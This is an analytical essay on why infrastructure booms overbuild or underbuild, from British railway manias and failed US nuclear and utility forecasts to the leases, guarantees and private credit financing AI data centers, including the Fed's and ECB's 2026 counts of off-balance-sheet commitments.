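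MacCarthy accepts that there is a shortage now but still expects a glut. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for new data center capacity will reach 86 GW in 2028, when only 68 GW will open. A glut can follow a shortage. On Britain's ten largest railways, passenger receipts rose 41% between 1843 and 1846 while track grew only 25%. Over the next three to four years, receipts rose 44% but track grew 110%, as the lines promoted during the good years opened.

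### Which booms people remember

There are few cases to learn from, and writers tend to pick the ones that ended in disaster. Historians seldom mention Britain's railway mania of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the famous one of the 1840s. Its share prices also crashed, but a few years later the lines were paying well, and investors decided that the crash had been a mistake. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, points out that the mania of the 1860s is also little known, although it added about as much track as that of the 1840s. Its investors, however, were deluded. Somebody who studied only the booms of the 1840s and the 1990s would conclude that every infrastructure boom ends badly, but an investor in 1844, looking back at the 1830s, had good reason to think that booms end well.

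Today's forecasters also have figures that, unlike WorldCom's claim, count actual use. Google reports how many tokens, which are roughly fragments of words, its AI systems process. According to figures MacCarthy cites, the monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026. That 330-fold increase was faster than the growth of internet traffic in 1995 and 1996. Extrapolating it could still mislead a planner. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, as internet traffic did in 1997, use would grow only fourfold during the two years it takes to build a large data center. But AI companies are not building for another 330-fold increase. One estimate MacCarthy cites has data center capacity doubling in 2027, far slower than the carriers' 500-fold expansion in four years, although newer chips will add to what each building can do.

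## What power stations show about error in both directions

Power stations are the best-documented case of building for a forecast. They take years to plan and decades to pay off, and in the United States regulators hold public hearings on who should pay when a forecast fails. Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In the 1970s utilities planned for far more demand than arrived, and in 2000 California ran short of electricity.

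### Growth of 7% a year

Rene Males ran load forecasting at the utility Commonwealth Edison, where some people considered it the easiest job in the company. According to EPRI Journal's *Planning for Uncertainty* (1978), the chairman told Males to "take a ruler and draw a line", because the forecast would never be off by more than a year.

Forecasting with a ruler worked because fast growth soon used up excess capacity. If a utility builds 10% too much, demand growing 7% a year catches up within a year and a half, but demand growing 2% a year takes almost five years.

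US electricity load grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In the early 1970s, most utilities had extended the old trend without allowing for a weaker economy or higher electricity prices. A utility with a peak load of 10 GW would have expected to need 19.9 GW ten years later, but at 2.6% growth its load would have reached only 12.9 GW. The 7 GW difference is the output of about seven large reactors, and at the slower rate load would have taken another 17 years to reach 19.9 GW.

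Forecasters were slow to correct themselves. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reviewed the national forecasts the industry had published every year since 1974. They had proved too high, and the industry had cut its projected growth rate each year. The figures below, from the federal Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), show the same decline in forecasts by region.

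| Period forecast | Southeast, growth in peak load per year | Northeast | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1977 | 10.8% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 1977 to 1986 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 1982 to 1991 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 4.2% |

By the end of 1982 utilities had canceled 100 nuclear units, 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half the cancellations. Utilities still finished enough plants to raise the *reserve margin*, the spare capacity above peak demand, from 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982. Some of the cancellations may have been mistakes too, because the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the abandoned reactors could have saved money by replacing power from oil and gas.

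### Washington's five reactors

The most expensive failure was in the Pacific Northwest, where a group of public utilities called the Washington Public Power Supply System set out to build five reactors at once. Electricity demand in the region had been growing 7% a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington's $2.25 billion nuclear power plant fiasco*. By the mid-1970s the utilities' joint forecast had fallen to 4.9%, which was still much too high.

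The forecast was also circular, according to a history of the case by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. Many small utilities had no forecasters and relied on the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams. They passed Bonneville's forecasts to an industry committee, which added up all the utilities' forecasts and reported the total back to Bonneville. The apparent agreement among dozens of utilities therefore came partly from Bonneville's own forecasts.

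Seattle commissioned its own study, which predicted that people would use less electricity as it became more expensive. In July 1976 the city council voted to stay out of the fourth and fifth reactors. That same month 88 other utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for them. Shortly before the deadline, consultants had told Bonneville that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth of what it would cost to generate it in a new reactor. Bonneville held the consultants' study back until October.

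The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. The Supply System borrowed to pay the interest on its earlier borrowing, and by 1981 interest took 45 cents of every dollar it raised. To cover its share of the costs, Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold between December 1979 and November 1983. The higher rates reduced the demand the plants were supposed to meet, and electricity use in the region fell.

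| Plants | Outcome | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Work stopped at 65% and 76% complete | Bonneville's customers, until 2028 |
| 2 | Running since 1984, at a cost of $3.2 billion instead of $465 million | Bonneville's customers, until 2044 |
| 4 and 5 | Abandoned in January 1982 | Mostly the bondholders |

Bonneville had agreed to cover the first three plants whether or not they ran, and the courts upheld those contracts. In late 2019 its customers still owed about $2.3 billion in principal and interest on the two of those plants that were never finished. But in June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to sign the contracts for plants 4 and 5. That summer the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in US history.

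Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder* reported that thousands of investors had lost their savings. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* puts their eventual recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar, although a class-action settlement of roughly $700 million would be closer to 30 cents before legal fees. The federal securities regulator closed its investigation without taking enforcement action (SEC, 1988).

The ruling spared the utilities' customers from these costs. OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle* estimates that this small cooperative's share would have been $45 million over thirty years, enough to raise its members' rates by 60%. Lenders had treated the take-or-pay contracts as nearly certain income, but that income depended on courts enforcing the contracts and buyers being able to pay.

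### Who paid for the other canceled plants

Shareholder-owned utilities supplied about three quarters of US electricity and had ordered most of the canceled reactors, so regulators had to divide the losses between shareholders and customers. The Energy Information Administration reviewed decisions on 21 canceled projects and found that regulators chose a compromise in 16 of them. Customers typically repaid the utility's spending over about ten years, but the utility earned no return on the money in the meantime.

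For a hypothetical canceled plant on those terms, investors bore about 28% of the cost, electricity customers 30% and income taxpayers 43%. Taxpayers bore a share because the utility deducted the loss from its taxable income. State rules ranged from New York's, which let utilities recover everything, to Oregon's, which let them recover nothing. Nationally, most of the cost fell on people who had little or no say in whether to build.

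### The stranded costs of the 1990s

Customers also had to pay extra for plants that utilities did finish. In the 1990s about two dozen states decided to let customers choose their electricity supplier. Regulated prices had covered the cost of expensive reactors and long-term power contracts, but a new supplier with cheap gas plants could charge less. If a utility still had $3 billion to pay off on a reactor whose power would bring in only $1 billion on the open market, the other $2 billion was a *stranded cost*.

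In 1995 the credit rating agency Moody's put US utilities' stranded costs at about $135 billion, and other estimates ran from well under $100 billion to about $200 billion. Utilities argued that they had built the plants with regulators' approval and should get their money back, and most states agreed. Customers paid through a surcharge, which they owed even if they changed supplier. Some states let utilities raise the money at once by issuing bonds, which customers repaid through their bills.

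The size of a stranded cost depends on a forecast of the market price, which can also be wrong. Gas became expensive in the 2000s, and many reactors that customers had helped pay off as uneconomic later made large profits for their owners. These customers paid once because the 1970s forecast was too high and again because the 1990s price forecast was too low.

### Wisconsin's closed coal plants

Wisconsin never opened its retail electricity market, but Kertscher and Kiefer (2026), in *As data centers loom, ratepayers in Wisconsin still owe $1 billion*, found that customers there still owed nearly $1 billion on power stations that had closed or soon would. The Pleasant Prairie coal plant shut in 2018, and customers will pay for it until 2039. The payments include a profit of nearly 10% a year for the owner, We Energies. A consumer group calculated that removing the profit on closed plants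 would save customers $300 million.

We Energies spent nearly $1 billion in 2011 to keep another coal plant, Oak Creek, running for thirty more years. By January 2026 the plant was due to close within the year, with about $650 million still owed. Gas and renewables had become cheaper than coal, and electricity use had stayed flat. The company says most of the Oak Creek debt paid for pollution controls that the law required. It also says that closing Pleasant Prairie saved $2.5 billion, mainly by avoiding running costs and further investment. Closing a plant can be the right decision even if customers are still paying for it, because they owe the debt whether or not the plant runs.

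Customers would save money if the utility refinanced the debt with bonds, which carry a lower rate than the utility's usual rate of profit. Wisconsin law allows this only for the cost of pollution controls and leaves the choice to the utility. We Energies did it for Pleasant Prairie, saving an estimated $40 million, but declined to do it for Oak Creek, where it would have saved $117.5 million.

A regulated utility earns a return on whatever it builds, so it has a reason to build too much. The owner in Crosier and colleagues' model of Texas has the opposite incentive, because new plants lower the price it receives for power. The same forecast could therefore lead to a surplus in one state and a shortage in another.

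### California's shortage

California's electricity sales rose by about 11% between 1990 and 1999, while its generating capacity fell slightly. Forecasters had become cautious, and by the early 1990s most long-term projections put growth at 2% a year or less, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Few companies wanted to build while the state was rewriting its market rules. California depended on imports, many of them from dams in the Northwest.

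A 1996 law froze retail prices so that utilities could use the gap between those prices and the cost of power to pay off their stranded costs. The utilities sold most of their fossil-fuel plants and bought power mainly on daily markets. They had very few long-term commitments, which looked sensible while power was cheap.

In 2000 dry weather reduced imports of hydroelectric power, gas prices rose and demand grew. The wholesale price rose from about $30 per megawatt-hour in 1999 to more than $300 in December 2000. San Diego's utility had already paid off its stranded costs, so the rate freeze no longer protected its customers, and their bills more than doubled that summer. The two largest utilities had to buy power for far more than they could charge for it. One of them, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Between January and May 2001 the grid operator ordered rolling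 blackouts on several days.

The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated how much of the price rise came from a real shortage. Wholesale power cost California $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000, up from $2.04 billion a year earlier. They attributed 21% of the increase to higher production costs, 20% to the extra profit that efficient plants would earn in any tight market, and the other 59%, about $4.1 billion, to *market power*, sellers' ability to raise the price by offering less or asking more. Traders at Enron and other companies also gamed the market's rules, for example by collecting payments for congestion relief they had not provided.

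Sellers have little market power when there is plenty of spare capacity, so these figures do not mean that underbuilding caused only two fifths of the damage. In the same study, prices were close to competitive in months of low demand. A lack of plants does not fully explain the January blackouts either. Demand was far below its summer peak, but an unusual number of plants were out of service, some because the utilities could no longer pay their owners. The shortage made manipulation profitable, and the manipulation and the frozen prices made the shortage much worse.

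California then overcorrected. In early 2001 it signed long-term contracts worth about $43 billion, near the top of the market, and prices collapsed that summer. Customers paid for those contracts for years. Independent companies across the country also rushed to build gas plants, adding roughly 200 GW in the first half of the decade. Several went bankrupt, including Mirant and NRG in 2003. Those losses fell mainly on shareholders and lenders, because the companies had no captive customers to charge.

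### How accurate utility plans have been

Many states require utilities to file long-term plans, so researchers can check the forecasts in them. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, compared the plans that 12 western utilities filed in the early and mid-2000s with what happened up to 2014.

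Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated how much electricity their customers would use. The errors ranged from 2% too low to 19% too high and averaged about 8% too high. On average, the utilities forecast growth of 1.6% a year, but actual growth was about zero. Eight of 11 forecasts of peak demand were also too high.

The 2008 recession explains part of the overestimation, but the utilities kept overestimating afterward because they expected a quick recovery. Forecasters in the 1970s had also treated slow growth as temporary. More complex models did somewhat better. Utilities with many industrial customers generally did worse, probably because factories are hard to predict and open or close all at once. The sample covers one region and one decade, so it cannot show that utilities always overestimate.

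Carvallo and colleagues also found that what utilities bought did not closely follow changes in load. A better forecast may therefore matter less than a plan for when the forecast is wrong. In their filings, some utilities calculated what would happen if demand were higher or lower than forecast, but few explained how they would respond.

Recent forecasts look more like those of the early 1970s. Texas expects its annual electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). That requires growth of more than 7% a year. Peak demand across North America is still rising, but Power Magazine reports that several regions have already lowered their 2026 forecasts because large customers were arriving more slowly than expected.

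### Which error costs more

The *EPRI Journal* article described a model that adds up the costs of plants, fuel, environmental damage and blackouts for different reserve margins. The total cost follows a U-shaped curve, which rises more steeply when there is too little capacity than when there is too much. A hypothetical utility with plenty of hydropower had the lowest total cost with a planned reserve of 24%, while one that relied on a few large plants needed almost 40%. A 1976 study by California's energy commission found that uncertainty about demand made it worth expanding faster.

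Suppose a spare megawatt costs $100,000 a year, and each megawatt-hour of shortage costs customers $10,000. The spare megawatt pays for itself if it prevents more than ten hours of shortage a year. On a tight grid it might prevent many more, but on a grid that already has a 33% reserve it would hardly ever run. Similarly, under the newsvendor rule, the best order is well above expected demand when running out is very expensive.

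An obvious weakness of this argument is that utilities fund EPRI and had reason to welcome a case for building more. Its conclusion also depends on what a plant costs, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a reactor rose more than fivefold between plants finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s. Many utilities built towards the reserves that such models recommended and ended up in financial trouble. The National Regulatory Research Institute (1984) noted that regulators had no firm rule for how much capacity a utility needs.

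The rival strategy, waiting for better information, is supported by Pindyck's models but depends on being able to build quickly once demand is clear. In 1978 a gas turbine took about two years to install and a reactor twelve or more, so a utility could wait if it was willing to rely on gas turbines and pay more for fuel. Brattle's *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* (2024) accepts that forecasts were usually too high in the past, but argues that forecasting too low has become more expensive because new plants and transmission lines now take longer to build and connect. According to the American Public Power Association, McKinsey's *Powering AI* also describes underbuilding as possibly the greater risk in the near term.

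### Households and data centers

The forecasts of the 1970s failed because millions of customers each used a little less electricity than expected, whereas today's plans can depend on the decisions of a few dozen customers. RMI's *Planning for uncertain data center demand*, which compares current gas projects to the nuclear commitments of the early 1970s, reports that Georgia regulators approved almost 10,000 MW of new capacity. The plan for that capacity is based on 15,600 MW of demand from 32 large customers, an average of nearly 490 MW each.

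If those 32 customers made their decisions independently, and each had an 80% chance of turning up, Georgia Power could expect about 26 of them, give or take two or three. But data center developers don't decide independently, because they all depend on demand for AI. Nearly all of them could arrive, or most could stay away, and a plan for 26 would be wrong in both cases. A data center may also end up needing a different amount of electricity from what its owner asked for, because chips and AI software keep improving while the utility builds the power station (Kury, 2025, *Data centers need electricity fast, but utilities need years*).

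Data centers also respond differently to prices. In the Northwest, higher rates led customers to use less. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 200 MW AI campus running at full power uses about $90 million of electricity a year. That is about 1% of the $8.2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates it costs to build, so its owner has little reason to cut back if the price doubles. If utilities spread the cost of new plants across all their customers, households will cut back while the data centers keep running.

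McKinsey argues that power stations are less likely than fibre to become stranded, because homes, factories and electric cars can use the electricity if data centers don't. Whether they use it, and how soon, depends on how fast ordinary demand grows. Suppose a utility has 8 GW of ordinary load and builds capacity for another 2 GW of data centers, which then leave. Ordinary demand would take 11 years to use up the spare capacity if it grew 2% a year, and 22 years at 1%. If demand stays flat, as it was in Wisconsin when coal plants there were losing money, nobody ever needs the spare capacity. A data center company can move its work to another state, leaving households to keep paying for the plant unless they move too or the utility's contract makes the data center owner pay for leaving.

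## What company accounts and central banks show about who is exposed

A utility that builds too much can often pass the cost on to its customers, who have nowhere else to buy power. The owner of an unneeded data center cannot, so the loss falls on whoever promised to rent the building, lent money for it or guaranteed its value. Companies disclose many of these promises, but usually in the notes to their accounts rather than among their debts. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) each tried to add them up.

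### How much a developer can still cancel

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a 200 MW campus that delivers about 167 MW to its computers and uses the rest for cooling and other overhead. The 167 MW can power roughly 1,170 cabinets of Nvidia chips. At about $4 million each, the cabinets cost $4.7 billion, more than the building and its power supply together.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Share of total |
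|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Building | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% |

A developer who cancels before ordering the equipment therefore risks at most about a third of the total, or $2.6 billion, and less if someone else will buy the land and the grid connection. An informal estimate from an online forum puts spending a year before completion at 5 to 20% of the total, which would be $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion for this campus. That makes sense if most of the equipment is delivered and billed in the last few months.

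However, a company can owe far more than it has spent. Suppose a cloud company agrees to rent the building for 15 years at $300 million a year and places a non-cancellable order for the $5.6 billion of equipment. A year before the opening, it may have paid almost nothing but promised to pay $10.1 billion. A project with little spending so far is cheap to stop only if the contracts also allow the company to stop.

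### Promises that do not count as debt

Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it starts using the asset. Until then, a 15-year lease on a half-built data center appears in a note to the accounts. According to Wachter and Wachter, Microsoft's total for leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026. The March figure is three times what Microsoft spent on buildings and equipment in its 2025 financial year. The leases start between its 2026 and 2031 financial years, so the liabilities will reach the balance sheet gradually.

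Take-or-pay contracts cover chips, power and computing. Cloud companies also rent computing from smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. As Wachter and Wachter explain, these deals count as service contracts rather than leases, so the customer records the payments as operating costs, not capital spending. A cloud company can therefore depend heavily on another company's data center without this appearing in its own investment figures. The totals for the five big companies also exclude the roughly $38 billion that CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda and xAI together spent on capital projects in 2025.

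A company that gives a residual value guarantee pays only if the asset ends up worth less than the guaranteed amount. If a company guarantees that a data center will be worth $20 billion in 2033 and it turns out to be worth $14 billion, the company pays the $6 billion difference. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that chip makers offer similar guarantees on chips that their customers use as security for loans. These guarantees are risky for chip makers because used chips are most likely to lose value when demand for new ones is also weak, so payments would come due as sales fell.

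| Promise | What the company owes if demand disappoints | When it reaches the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lease not yet begun | Rent for the whole term | When the company starts using the building |
| Take-or-pay contract | The agreed payments, even for unused goods or services | Mostly as the supplier delivers |
| Residual value guarantee | The shortfall in value, up to any cap | Often only when a payout becomes probable |

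### Why outsiders lend

Big technology companies traditionally paid for their data centers themselves (Fortune, 2025). Many now sign a long lease with a developer, who borrows against the promised rent. Lenders care mostly about the tenant's credit, so the lease is valuable to the developer before the building exists. AI companies can use the same route indirectly. In the March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported financing on this scale alone, so they effectively relied on the credit of the cloud companies.

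The draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the cloud companies' extra computing will require about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from sources outside those companies. Debt would make up about 40% of the total, including about $800 billion of *private credit*, which is lending by investment funds and similar lenders rather than by banks or through the public bond market.

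Van Nieuwerburgh argues that borrowing against the buildings is much heavier than a 40% debt share suggests. The cloud companies tend to buy the chips with their own money, while developers borrow perhaps 70 to 80% of the cost of the building and power supply. For the 200 MW campus, a 75% loan on the $2.6 billion building and power supply comes to $1.95 billion, which is only 24% of the full $8.2 billion cost. If the tenant left and the building and power supply sold for half their cost, $1.3 billion, the developer's investors would lose their entire $650 million and the lenders would lose another $650 million. The lenders could not recover any of this from the chips, because the tenant owns them.

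### Meta's Hyperion deal

The best-documented example is Hyperion, a campus of about 2 GW that Meta is building in northeast Louisiana. Meta owned all of it until October 2025, when it sold 80% to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specializes in private credit.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total investment at around $30 billion. At the prices he uses, the buildings and power infrastructure for 2 GW would cost $26 billion and the computing equipment another $56 billion. The deal therefore appears to cover the buildings and power infrastructure but not the computing equipment, which Meta would have to buy separately.

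Beignet Investor LLC, a company created for the purpose, issued $27.3 billion of bonds, so Meta did not borrow the money itself, as the newsletter writer highyieldharry emphasizes in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. The bonds make up about 90% of the total investment, well above the 70 to 80% that Van Nieuwerburgh considers usual. highyieldharry treats Beignet as Blue Owl's vehicle, whereas the blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, describes Meta as a 20% owner of it. Either way, the bonds stay off Meta's balance sheet.

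The rating agency S&P still rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta, because Meta's rent will repay them. Interest at 6.58% comes to about $1.8 billion a year. More than three years of interest falls due before Meta starts paying rent on June 1, 2029, so the vehicle has to cover it from the money it raised.

Meta's lease has five four-year terms, ending in 2049. findvalue23 attributes the short terms to the rating agencies, which might have treated a single 20-year lease as debt. Meta may leave at the end of any term. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, it made that acceptable to lenders by guaranteeing the residual value for the first 16 years. The blogger kendoble (2026) describes the guarantee as capped and declining over time, and adds that Meta need not record it unless a payout is probable (*$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote*). Bloomberg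 Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

| What happens | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Construction is late | Meta pays full rent from June 2029 and gets credits back gradually |
| Costs exceed 105% of the budget | Meta |
| Meta leaves in 2033, 2037 or 2041 | Meta covers the shortfall in the site's value, up to the cap |
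| The shortfall exceeds the cap | Blue Owl's funds first, then the bondholders |
| The site loses value during the last four-year term | The owners, then the holders of any debt still unpaid |

Meta's right to leave the lease gives it real flexibility if its own plans go wrong but very little if the demand forecast for the whole industry proves too high. These accounts don't give the size of the cap, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the guaranteed value in 2033 is $24 billion. If Meta has too much capacity but its rivals are short, somebody might pay $24 billion for the site, and Meta could leave at no cost. If the whole industry has too much capacity, the site might sell for only $9 billion, and leaving would cost Meta $15 billion.

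Bondholders seem comfortable with the arrangement. highyieldharry reports that the bonds soon traded at about 110% of face value. Their confidence is in Meta, though, which could probably pay the rent from its advertising income even if AI disappointed. Lending against a similar building with a weaker tenant would be much riskier.

### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026 included a new section, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes its main count. By the middle of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Their ordinary debt was about $800 billion.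 EconoTimes reports that it passed that level by the second quarter, while Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as expecting it to do so before the end of the year.

The Fed warned readers not to compare the $3 trillion directly with the debt, because it adds up future payments without discounting them. A lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, those payments are worth about $10.4 billion when the lease starts. If the lease starts in three years, it is equivalent to a debt of about $9 billion today, or 60% of the $15 billion.

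Barr described the total as a "potential maximum nominal value". A tenant gets a building for its rent, and a buyer under a take-or-pay contract gets chips or power that are worth something even in a slump. A guarantor may never pay anything. But the seven companies may also support projects without having promised to in writing. EconoTimes reports the Fed's view that big technology companies may absorb losses from weaker partners and so have more at stake than their balance sheets suggest.

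Ordinary borrowing is also growing fast. By October 2026, issuers had sold more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt rose from under 6% to about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies. At least $1.1 trillion of it is now outstanding in public markets, and nobody knows exactly how much private debt there is on top of that.

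The Fed also found that the holders of the riskier part include high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms). Some of the eventual losers could therefore be people with life insurance or a pension who never chose to invest in AI.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds, utilities and special-purpose companies like Hyperion's. But that total includes some of the safest borrowers in the world, and utilities that would still have customers if every data center closed. The Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, and its annual stress test covers these exposures. Banks still bear some of the risk that private lenders have taken on, because they lend to those lenders too.

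Financial professionals have become much more worried about AI. In September and October, the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks might threaten the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) mentioned AI, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring and 30% in the survey before that, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The AI category also includes high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks. The surveys show rising concern, but they don't measure how likely a crisis is.

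### What the European Central Bank added

On November 18, the ECB published its own count, which put off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). It covered the Fed's seven companies plus Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments, about $895 billion in its October filing, may explain most of the difference between the ECB's and the Fed's totals, although the two central banks used different methods and the dates do not quite match.

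Six ECB economists explained in a separate box how a lease can act like a debt. The tenant promises payments that it can't easily avoid, and the owner borrows against those payments from banks, bond investors or private credit funds. The cash flows are the same as if the tenant had borrowed directly, but no liability appears on its balance sheet. If earnings disappoint, the economists expect the full debt to appear gradually on the tenant's balance sheet, which would weaken its credit rating.

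Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles back onto its books. Citigroup did so suddenly, to prevent downgrades and forced sales. The comparison is imperfect for Microsoft, whose leases will reach its balance sheet as the buildings open, in good years or bad, and whose investors can already read the total in the notes. A deal like Hyperion is closer to the Citigroup case, because a bad year could leave Meta with a large bill from a guarantee it has never recorded.

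The ECB economists were also concerned that circular stakes, like those in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, inflate reported demand. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The AI company may later earn enough to justify the purchase, but another developer that treats those sales as evidence of demand is partly relying on the chip maker's own investment decision. Rising share prices similarly add to investors' reported income. Alphabet and Amazon both reported income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, also a large customer of both.

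In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB concluded that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, although they could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. The Bank of England, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it was making trouble more likely to spread between markets. It also found that spillovers had so far been limited and that the UK system had been resilient.

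### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is about 13 times its revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Excluding the $213.8 billion that comes with termination rights or conditions, the commitments still equal about ten years of revenue at that rate. A company whose sales are growing quickly will have commitments that are large relative to its current sales, so the timing of the payments matters more than the ratio.

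If these commitments fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. To keep computing and infrastructure at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need annual revenue of about $154 billion, 2.3 times the present rate. Over five years, it would owe $179 billion a year and need annual revenue of $309 billion, 4.5 times the present rate. Anthropic has grown that much in a single year before. It would be in trouble if growth stopped soon after its suppliers had built capacity for it, but fairly comfortable if revenue reached even half of the more optimistic forecasts.

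Its suppliers have built, or will build, largely because of these promises. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 spending estimate for Amazon partly on plans to supply Anthropic with 5 GW of capacity and OpenAI with 2 GW, both using Amazon's own chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, 7 GW would cost about $287 billion, though Amazon's chips may be cheaper than the Nvidia chips he assumed. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would lose its customer for the 5 GW and have to write down its Anthropic shares at the same time.

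OpenAI's plans show that an announced commitment may not be firm. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. If the $1.4 trillion were spread evenly over the eight years, $875 billion would fall in the first five, so the new plan was about a third smaller. The totals differ by more, 57%, because they cover different periods.

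In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Early in 2026 the companies replaced this plan with a $30 billion share purchase. The letter was not a take-or-pay contract, so neither company had to pay the other for abandoning it. Headline totals tended to include such letters alongside firm contracts.

A revision like this does the most damage to a supplier that has already borrowed to build. Oracle reportedly had a $300 billion contract with OpenAI and is the smallest of the five big spenders. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Oracle will spend $105 billion on capital projects in 2027, more than the $90 billion of revenue it forecasts for its 2027 financial year. Microsoft or Alphabet could much more easily cover the loss of a large AI customer with revenue from their other businesses.

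### Tighter credit in 2026

Lenders had begun to hesitate by early 2026. Powerloom's *The First Fissures*, a newsletter, reported that Blue Owl was struggling to find lenders for one AI project and that banks were having trouble selling on $38 billion of loans for an Oracle campus at the price they wanted. Oracle then announced plans to raise $50 billion by selling shares and bonds. Powerloom interpreted this as an attempt to protect Oracle's credit rating by relying less on private credit.

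By the autumn, the pressure was much clearer in some markets than in others. The ECB reported that investors were demanding a larger premium on the cloud companies' bonds relative to other corporate bonds. The Fed found that premiums on investment-grade debt as a whole had hardly moved and those on high-yield debt had risen slightly (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*). Both remained below their long-run medians. Prices of business development companies had fallen, and some funds were limiting how much money investors could withdraw. The Bank of England reported that investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, which contributed to market volatility.

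Borrowers had still issued $680 billion of debt by October. Advait Arun had warned that many data center loans would need refinancing at about the same time, but he now worries less about that. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) attributes his change of view to large bond sales like Hyperion's, which investors price "closer to Treasuries than AI". He still sees a mismatch between long debts and the assets and cash flows behind them, because chips lose value faster than many contracts run out.

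Higher interest rates alone would not stop much construction. On the $1.95 billion loan for the 200 MW campus, an extra percentage point costs about $20 million a year. If the $5.6 billion of equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the first year's loss is $1.4 billion, or 70 times as much. Tighter credit matters more when a lender refuses to lend or asks for a stronger tenant. A developer whose tenant is Meta can still borrow, but one whose tenant is a start-up may have to abandon the site. Tighter credit therefore mostly removes risk from projects with weaker tenants, while the largest commitments keep growing.

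### Reasons for calm

The big companies are much richer than the carriers that laid fibre in the 1990s. The Fed noted that strong cash flows had limited their need to borrow until this year. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, but said the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

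Rough arithmetic supports this view. The $3 trillion that the Fed counted would come to $300 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. The five largest cloud companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and their operating cash flow was larger still. Some of the $3 trillion will also appear in next year's capital spending, since companies record the chips they have ordered as investment when they arrive. In a slump, these companies could stop placing new orders and pay for the old ones out of their other income. Their shareholders would lose heavily, but their lenders would probably be repaid.

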